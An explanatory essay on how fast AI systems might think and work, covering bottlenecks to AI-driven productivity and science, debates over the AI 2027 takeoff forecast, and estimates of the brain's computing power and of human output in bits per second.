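The gain in lines of code nearly disappears by the time a version is ready for release. Some of this drop comes from how output is measured. A team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year however much code each one contains, and AI may write longer code for the same function. The last row also leaves out agents that work alone because they can't release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

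Demirer and colleagues looked at finished apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A growing share of them find almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them, and the data can't show which.

The study explains the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous one with human effort. How well more of one can make up for a lack of the other is their elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is worthless without extra human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is low. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), the formula for one step is:

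*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)*

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by an estimated 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law is the same formula with exponents of −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. With equal weights, it would allow output to double. The estimated bottleneck is therefore tighter than Amdahl's law implies, and the loss repeats at every step.

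These numbers describe how people organised software work between 2022 and 2026. Demirer expects companies could gain more by making teams smaller and moving people to the later steps, or by using AI for those steps too. He and colleagues studied a company that automated much of its reviewing and completed twice as many pull requests per developer.

### Experiments and calendar time

Forecasts of very fast machine thought matter most for science and technology, where people expect it to bring decades of progress within a few years. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that this expectation confuses intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that a mind can solve any problem by thinking about it hard enough.

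Kelly's main example is ageing. Nobody can work out how cells age from the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting them requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Simulations can run faster than the real thing, but checking them against it takes calendar time. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps significantly, but denies that discoveries will come within hours or days of its arrival.

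Dario Amodei agrees with much of this, although he expects AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent machine: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He adds that experiments often have to be done one after another, which sets a minimum time for a project like curing a cancer.

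He still thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often. By his estimate, biologists make about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool or method, and these account for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many of these discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes.

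Amodei's argument is about throughput, while Kelly's is mostly about latency. He thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once. A cell culture might still take a month, but a thousand can grow at once if there is enough laboratory space. Both arguments could therefore be right, because there could be ten times as many discoveries a year even if the slowest ones take about as long as they do now.

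The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because it relies on hindsight. In the 1980s there were many oddities of bacteria to study, and even a very good biologist would have had to test a lot of them to learn which one deserved attention.

Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking a month, with a month of thought after each one. Instant thinking shortens the project from 20 months to ten. If better thinking also makes half the experiments unnecessary, the project takes five months. Amodei expects this effect to grow over time, for example if researchers learn to replace animal experiments with tests on cells. The main uncertainty in the dispute is probably how much time this can save, which none of the arguments here measure.

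Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues that institutions, laws and human failings will slow progress more than Amodei expects. A critic in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he imagines machines only 100 times faster than the best people, and gives no reason why AI should stop at that level of intelligence. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks extra intelligence will help less and less as other factors limit progress.

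### AI research on a fixed number of chips

Research on AI could escape many of these limits, since its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow. But those experiments need a lot of computing power, so sceptics argue that a company with millions of automated researchers but the same number of chips couldn't test new ideas much faster than before.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's contributors, accepts that this is partly true but argues that making the same researchers think faster should still help, even if adding more researchers would not. The team behind the scenario also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most expected it to go somewhat faster.

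Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a month, each lasting three days, and researchers need two days to study the results and plan the next round. The laboratory completes six rounds a month, with about 17 experiments in each. If studying and planning took no time, it would complete ten rounds of ten. It would run the same number of experiments but could learn from earlier results nine times instead of five. This benefit is modest, and it is the most that faster thinking could provide.

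The *Takeoff Forecast* behind the AI 2027 scenario estimates that AI would speed up research much more, by 25 times if it is better than the best human researchers, 250 times if it is vastly better, and 2,000 times if it is superintelligent. By Amdahl's law, a 250-fold speedup is possible only if the work AI can't speed up takes less than 0.4% of the original time, or just under two minutes of an eight-hour day. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the limit is about 14 seconds.

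*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that the parts of AI research that AI speeds up least will limit the overall gain. A follow-up, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives a hypothetical example in which AI research consists of 200 activities. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the last ten. If those ten make up even 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster.

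The forecast would not change very much if 1% of the work could not be sped up. In the forecast, people alone would need an estimated 95 years to get from the vastly better AI researcher to superintelligence. At 250 times the speed, this step takes less than five months. A 1% remainder limits the speedup to 100 times, at which the step takes just over 11 months. A 5% remainder limits it to 20 times, and the step takes almost five years. The 95-year estimate has an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million, so the multiplier may not be the most important unknown.

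One reply to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is that the ten difficult activities couldn't exist, because the forecast's AI researcher is by definition better than people at everything. No tasks would be left for slower humans, and only a shortage of computing power could hold research back. According to the reply, better judgement about which experiments to run, along with perfect execution, could make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful.

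The reply is right that Amdahl's law alone can't settle the matter, because the law takes the amount of slow work as given. But the factor of 100 is an intuition, and the forecast put the benefit of the AI tools of its time at only 1.03 to 1.3 times. The software studies don't show what complete automation would do, because people still did much of the reviewing and releasing.

### When the first to act wins

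When the outcome depends on who acts first, a small difference in speed can be worth a great deal. Suppose two trading firms spot the same bargain, and an order from either takes one millisecond to reach the exchange. One firm's program decides in one microsecond and the other's in ten. Including transit time, the first firm is less than 1% faster, but its order arrives first and it gets the whole trade. Amdahl's law limits the size of this lead, but any lead is enough unless random delays reverse the order.

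Gwern's point that speed can substitute for intelligence also holds for control systems, where precision can make up for a lack of either. For example, if a machine is balancing a pole that tips at 20 centimetres per second, a controller that checks the pole every millisecond never finds it more than a fifth of a millimetre out of place, and a very simple rule can correct that. A controller that checks five times a second has to deal with errors of four centimetres, and needs to predict how the pole will move.

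The computer game StarCraft, in which players command armies in real time, rewards speed in a similar way. AlphaStar, an AI system, could direct individual units with superhuman speed and precision. Gwern argues that such a system can win this way without a superior strategy, which is why researchers tried to limit its speed. Nobody could impose such a limit on an opponent outside a game. Gwern's most extreme example is viruses, which have no intelligence but multiply before many of their hosts can respond.

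Speed can't always make up for poor judgement. A trading program that reacts first to a false report loses money first, and a researcher who publishes a wrong result a month before anyone else gains very little. Conversely, Gwern notes that a somewhat smarter controller can compensate for a slow and clumsy robot hand. Speed is most valuable when the right action is easy to recognise and the reward goes to whoever takes it first.

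## How the brain's operations per second are estimated

Estimates of the brain's operations per second describe how much computing power a computer would need to match a brain, not how many operations the brain itself performs. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a detailed estimate of this kind. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. The study grew out of arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, who was one of the organisation's technical advisers.

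Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge across a river when the only existing bridge is steel. A builder can work out how many bricks would do the same job, even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge equals. That number of bricks is enough, but a better design might need fewer. Similarly, an estimate from the brain gives an amount of computing that should be enough, but it may be far more than the minimum.

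*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes four ways to estimate the brain's operations per second. One can count the signals between neurons, scale up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, divide the brain's energy use by the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit, or compare how much information brains and computers move around. All four leave out whether the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to use its FLOP/s, and whether anybody can create the right software.

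### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting signals, which he calls the mechanistic method. A process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, and their cost is:

*FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike*

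The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. This is lower than the rates in many recordings, which tend to miss neurons that hardly ever fire. It also fits the brain's energy supply. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated the cortex's actual average at 0.16 spikes per second.

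A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can reproduce this with one addition, so the lowest estimate is 1 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover complications. Sarpeshkar (2010), for example, budgets 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The two ends of the range are then:

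*low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s*

*high: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s*

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update every neuron a thousand times per second or more, even when no spike arrives. The number of operations this takes depends on how much of the neuron's electrical behaviour the model includes.

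| Model of a neuron | Cost per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP per millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model includes more detail than a computer would need to match the brain's abilities. He therefore estimates that firing decisions take about as much computation as spikes at synapses, and he expects learning to fall in the same range. His overall estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Adding the three amounts would triple both ends of the range, but he considers that more precise than the inputs justify.

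Kurzweil had earlier used the same formula with other inputs. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second at each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶, a figure he also gave in Edge. In 2005 he gave about 10¹⁶, assuming that a connection resets in five milliseconds. Both figures require every connection to be constantly active. At Carlsmith's firing rates, the same 100 trillion connections would handle only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second.

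Ralph Merkle also estimated 10¹⁶ operations per second in 1989, but he assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil and only 10 impulses per second. The two estimates agree partly by coincidence, because their differences in synapse count and firing rate nearly cancel out. Von Neumann counted nerve cells instead of synapses. He multiplied 10 billion cells by about 14 distinct impressions per second each and got about 10¹¹ bits per second, far below the later estimates.

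### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina instead of counting spikes. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec treated its job as detecting edges and movement, which robot vision programs could already do.

In his 1998 version of the calculation, the retina handles about ten images per second, each with a million points, and a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or movement at one point. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scaled up by that factor:

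*1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina*

*10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain*

Both steps are uncertain. Carlsmith points out that the retina can also anticipate movement, adapt to different lighting and signal that something expected is missing. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. These estimates could be too low, because the networks don't reproduce everything the retina does, or too high, because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the job requires.

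The factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain could be from a thousand to a million, depending on whether the comparison is by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, so a comparison by cell count would give a factor of about a thousand. Applying the whole range to Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain, and applying it to the neural network figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so even a perfect figure for it might not scale to the whole brain.

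Carlsmith tries the same approach with the visual cortex, the region that receives signals from the retina. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second. They also recognise things more reliably than the network, and in his middle case Carlsmith assumes that matching them would take 100 times as much computing:

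*10⁹ FLOP × 10 images per second × 100 = 10¹² FLOP/s for human-level recognition*

The visual cortex has perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons, and he assumes that 1% of its capacity goes to this kind of task. Recognition then uses 0.01–0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls some of these inputs "very made-up" and treats the result as only weak evidence that his range from counting spikes isn't much too low.

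Kurzweil also made such estimates in 2005. A simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, needed about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 10¹⁵ per second. He estimated about 10¹⁴ from a program that located sounds. These figures are 10 to 100 times lower than his better-known estimate of 10¹⁶. Drexler (2019) compared several AI systems for vision, speech and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough.

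### The energy cost of erasing information

Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. According to Landauer's principle, this minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

*20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second*

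Ordinary arithmetic erases information. A computer that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 can't recover the two numbers it started with. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With eight bits per FLOP the limit is about 10²¹, and with the multiplication circuits in current chips it is about 10¹⁹. Sandberg (2016) gives a limit of about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second because he uses a lower energy per bit.

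None of these figures is a strict upper limit on what a computer would need to match the brain. In theory, a physical system can carry out very long computations while erasing almost no information. If the brain did this, a conventional computer might need more FLOP/s to match it than 20 watts could ever power.

Carlsmith considers it unlikely that the brain needs as much computation as the thermodynamic limit allows, partly because several experts were confident that its real needs are far lower. Laughlin et al. (1998) estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum. If that held for the whole brain, 20 watts would cover only about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. This is close to the range from counting spikes, although that range is in FLOP rather than bits.

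### Counting messages between nodes

AI Impacts proposed comparing brains and computers by how fast they move information, using a standard test for supercomputers. In the test, a computer searches a large random network of points joined by links, called edges. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS).

AI Impacts estimates the brain's speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. With 180 to 320 trillion synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second at each, the brain's rate is about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Comparing this rate with a supercomputer's TEPS score doesn't require assuming how many arithmetic operations a spike equals.

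To convert the brain's score in TEPS (traversed edges per second) to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight leading supercomputers, which had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At 500, the brain's score corresponds to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This result seems to be only weak support for Carlsmith's range, because both estimates start from nearly the same count of spikes. The main difference is that this one counts at least 500 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. That figure comes from the design of supercomputers, and a brain could have a very different balance between communication and calculation.

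The computer scientist Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, also compared communication in brains and computers but got a lower figure. He loosely estimated that the brain moves information about as well as NVIDIA's V100 chip, or somewhat less well. If the brain's computing capacity is also similar to the chip's, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith didn't check either calculation in detail.

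### How much detail to simulate

Most of the disagreement over the brain's operations per second is about how much of its biology a computer has to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate a whole brain at different levels of detail.

| What the simulation includes | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Simplified activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
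| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome (the small molecules in cells) | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between individual spikes and the metabolome. The estimates of operations per second for these two levels differ by a factor of ten million. Carlsmith notes that the estimate for spikes seems inconsistent with those for the other levels, and that the method used for those levels would give 10¹⁹ operations per second.

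A finer simulation takes more computation, but it may not behave any more like a brain. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a chip that has about 20 billion transistors and ticks about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip can do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

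Counting every neuron could overestimate the operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A digital computer is much less noisy and might not need as much duplication.

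But a simple model can leave out something essential. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Researchers still had trouble measuring what the neurons do, which the wiring alone reveals little about, and a lack of FLOP/s didn't seem to be the main obstacle.

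The estimate also depends on when operations are counted. Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Updating every synapse each millisecond would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, and shorter time steps would require more. Some neurons in the owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, though such precision may be rare.

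### Computation inside a neuron

A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, fine branches that spread from the cell body. The simplest models treat dendrites as wires that pass every signal on to be added up. But dendrites can also produce electrical pulses of their own, and signals that arrive together on one branch can have a larger effect than the same signals on separate branches.

Beniaguev et al. (2021) tried to find how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate a single cortical neuron. Nobody can yet record all the inputs to a living neuron at once, so they used a detailed computer simulation of one. They fed it random inputs and trained networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. In the 2020 preprint, the successful network had seven layers with 128 channels each and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the simulated neuron's voltage.

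Carlsmith calculated what this network costs to run. For each millisecond of the neuron's activity, it needs:

*first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiplications*

*other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiplications*

Counting one addition for each multiplication, the network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Much of the difficulty of imitating the neuron came from one type of synaptic receptor, the NMDA receptor. Without its effects, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the neuron.

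There are several reasons to think this figure is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network could do the same job. They also tried to predict every spike very precisely, while the brain may often use only the average firing rate. In Poirazi et al. (2003), a network with just two layers accounted for 94% of the variation in another simulated neuron, although the two studies used different cells and inputs.

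A network that predicts a neuron's behaviour may also do much more computing than the neuron usefully does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can take a supercomputer to predict but can't do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a living neuron a task their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

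Amodei offered a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then decides whether to fire, which takes 1,000 FLOP for the additions and 10 for the decision. Now suppose its dendrites have ten branches, and each adds up 100 inputs and makes its own 10-FLOP decision before passing the result on. The total rises only from 1,010 FLOP to 1,120. Because the dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these decisions than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

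This argument works well if the model updates every input at every time step, but it is weaker if the model updates an input only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average. The simple neuron then needs only 11 FLOP per millisecond, one for the spike and ten for the decision. A neuron with 100 branches would need about 1,100 FLOP per millisecond, a hundred times as much, if the model had to recompute every branch each millisecond. It's unclear whether a model would have to do this.

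In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers put the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s by directly estimating the computation in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. He attributed nearly all of it to the cerebellum and considered the total a lower limit because it left out learning and most of the cell's chemistry.

According to Carlsmith, the cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and it uses less than 10% of its energy. It would be surprising if a region that uses so little energy did almost all of the brain's computing. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly had only mildly affected intelligence, though other cases are severe and movement can suffer. The cerebellum may still be essential for some skilled tasks, so a computer that had to match the whole brain couldn't leave it out.

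### Learning and slow chemical signals

Experience changes the strength of synapses, so a computer that matches the brain must also calculate these changes. In the simplest models, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects. Each update may take three to five FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, takes about twice as much computing as running a network that doesn't learn. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

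Carlsmith budgets 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning but calls it one of his largest uncertainties. Energy use gives a rough check. Lennie estimates that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If the number of operations is proportional to energy use, learning would less than double the total. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the gates that let charged particles into a cell. There are far more ion channels than synapses, so learning this way could take many more operations.

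Some neurons also send slower signals by releasing neuropeptides, molecules that drift between cells and act on groups of them, with effects that can last minutes. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptides. If every neuron released a packet every three seconds, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁰ releases per second, 300 times fewer than Carlsmith's lowest count of spikes at synapses. Modeling each release would have to take hundreds of FLOP to change the estimate much.

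Slow processes could still require a lot of computation if many substances interact and a model has to update them all as often as the fastest ones. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, probably add less. Some respond to signals and influence synapses, but there are only about as many glia as neurons, and one estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if modeling each glial cell took as many operations as modeling a neuron, glia would at most roughly double the total, which is a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

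### The estimates side by side

The estimates use different units, so they can't be compared directly. A calculation at a synapse may correspond to one FLOP or many, and bits measure information rather than operations.

| Author | Year | Method | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 1958 | Impressions received by nerve cells | 10¹¹ | bits per second |
| Merkle | 1989 | Impulses at synapses | 10¹⁶ | synapse operations per second |
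| Moravec | 1998 | Scaling up from the retina | 10¹⁴ | instructions per second |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Calculations at connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ | calculations per second |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Scaling up from hearing and the cerebellum | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | calculations per second |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Simulation at different levels of detail | 10¹⁵–10⁴³ | FLOP/s |
| Dettmers | 2015 | Computation inside neurons | 10²¹ | FLOP/s |
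| AI Impacts | 2015 | Messages between neurons | 2 × 10¹³–6 × 10¹⁴ | TEPS |
| Sandberg | 2016 | Energy limit on erasing information | 2 × 10²² (upper limit) | irreversible operations per second |
| Drexler | 2019 | Comparison with AI systems | 10¹⁵ | FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Spikes, firing decisions and learning | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ | FLOP/s |
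| Beniaguev et al., scaled up by Carlsmith | 2021 (preprint 2020) | Network that imitates one neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | FLOP/s |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the probability that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times as much, at under 10%. This leaves considerable room for values between the two. His median estimate for the type of brain model he studied most closely is also about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

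He finds the arguments for values below his main range more convincing than those for values above it, partly because it's easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that nothing less would do. He acknowledges that his choice of experts may also have favoured low figures. Some of those experts thought the brain's complexity should count as essential until someone shows otherwise. Coefficient Giving now publishes the study with a warning that some of its content may be out of date, but the estimates haven't changed since 2020.

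## Why operations per second do not measure intelligence

The number of people or brains a computer equals depends on how many operations per second each is assumed to be worth. The fastest supercomputers do about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is 10¹⁸ times as fast as a person who does one sum per second. A computer at that speed equals 1,000 brains if a brain is worth 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match one, but only a ten-thousandth of a brain if a brain is worth 10²².

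The arithmetic is right each time, but the answers differ by a factor of up to 10²² because they compare the computer with different things. The figure of one sum per second leaves out everything else the person's brain is doing, such as seeing the page and keeping the body upright. The figure of 10¹⁵ is an estimate of how much hardware would be sufficient. The figure of 10²² is close to the maximum number of bits per second that the brain's energy supply would allow it to erase. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that a brain working at that limit could change one bit at every synapse at least seven million times per second. The average synapse receives about one spike per second at most, so the brain probably works far below this limit.

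Even without the extreme estimates, there is no usable conversion from operations per second to brains. Across Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, the computer equals anywhere from 10 to 100,000 brains.

### Ten bits per second

One alternative is to measure what people do with their brains. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated human output in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A fast typist copies 120 words per minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

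*2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second*

Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to about 1,000 different strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second. The count excludes how hard the typist hits each key, since that doesn't change the text.

The low rate seems to hold even when finger speed isn't the limit. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder took in the arrangement of a scrambled cube in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities.

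| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The eye's light-sensitive cone cells can take in about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times the typist's output. Zheng and Meister consider this gap unexplained. They estimate that even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the typist's total output.

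Neuroscientists have disputed what the number covers. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a fuller version of this objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

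Matt Angle of Paradromics, a brain implant company, estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing the body's posture as it moves takes about 465 bits per second. He assumes 14 major joint groups with ten positions each, recorded ten times per second. Like counting all the keys on a keyboard, this overestimates the information, because the position of a walker's knee is easy to predict from its position a tenth of a second earlier. But his objection doesn't depend on the exact figure.

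*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why measuring behavior in bits per second misses so much of what the body does. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses a turn a few times per second, and only those choices are counted. The grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch needed to make each turn add no bits of their own. On this reading, 10 bits per second is roughly the rate of deliberate choices, and most of the brain's computing may go into carrying them out.

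Bits per second also do not reflect how difficult a choice is. A chess player who spends an hour choosing one of 35 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.0014 bits per second. Angle points out that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a one-bit decision. Bits per second can therefore be lowest when someone is thinking hardest, so they are no better than operations per second as a measure of intelligence.

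Operations per second are only loosely connected to the rate of text output. A brain rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second does 100 trillion operations for each bit it types. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. A token carries 3.75 bits, counted the same way as for typing, so GPT-5 needs roughly 30 to 160 billion operations per bit. It produces about 600 to 4,000 times as much text per operation as the brain, but that does not mean it is that many times as intelligent.

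### A brain's worth of tokens

Ege Erdil converted the brain's rating into tokens directly. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he assumes that a large language model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations for each forward pass:

*10¹⁵ operations per second ÷ 10¹² per token = 1,000 tokens per second*

*10¹⁵ operations per second ÷ 10¹¹ per token = 10,000 tokens per second*

A brain with that rating has enough computing capacity to run the model at 750 to 7,500 words per second. No person thinks nearly that fast. Those rates are about 120 to 1,200 times Epoch AI's figure for the human pace, 380 words per minute.

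Erdil used the calculation to argue that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people, but it works better as an argument against the conversion. The brain may spend most of its operations on things other than words, do far more work per word than a model does, or perform well under 10¹⁵ operations per second. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations. Using Carlsmith's range instead of the single figure gives results from 10 to a million tokens per second.

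The same uncertainty affects the comparison Erdil prefers, between the total arithmetic of all AIs and that of all people. If each person's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, eight billion people perform 8 × 10²⁴, and matching them would take about eight billion H100 chips. It would take 80 million chips at the low end of Carlsmith's range and 800 billion at the high end.

One commenter objected that people care how fast a system solves problems, not how many operations it performs. He wrote that AI was already far faster than people at every task it could do. Erdil replied that "far faster" could mean very different ratios. A person types perhaps one word per second and a model writes about 20, while a computer multiplies 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. The commenter was right to measure speed by finished tasks, but the ratio then depends on the task.

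### Positions per second in chess

Chess makes it easier to separate speed from method, because the result of each game shows which player was better. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while IBM credited Kasparov with about three. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. The match was still close, at 3½ points to 2½, because Kasparov made up for a speed ratio of nearly 70 million by knowing which positions were worth examining.

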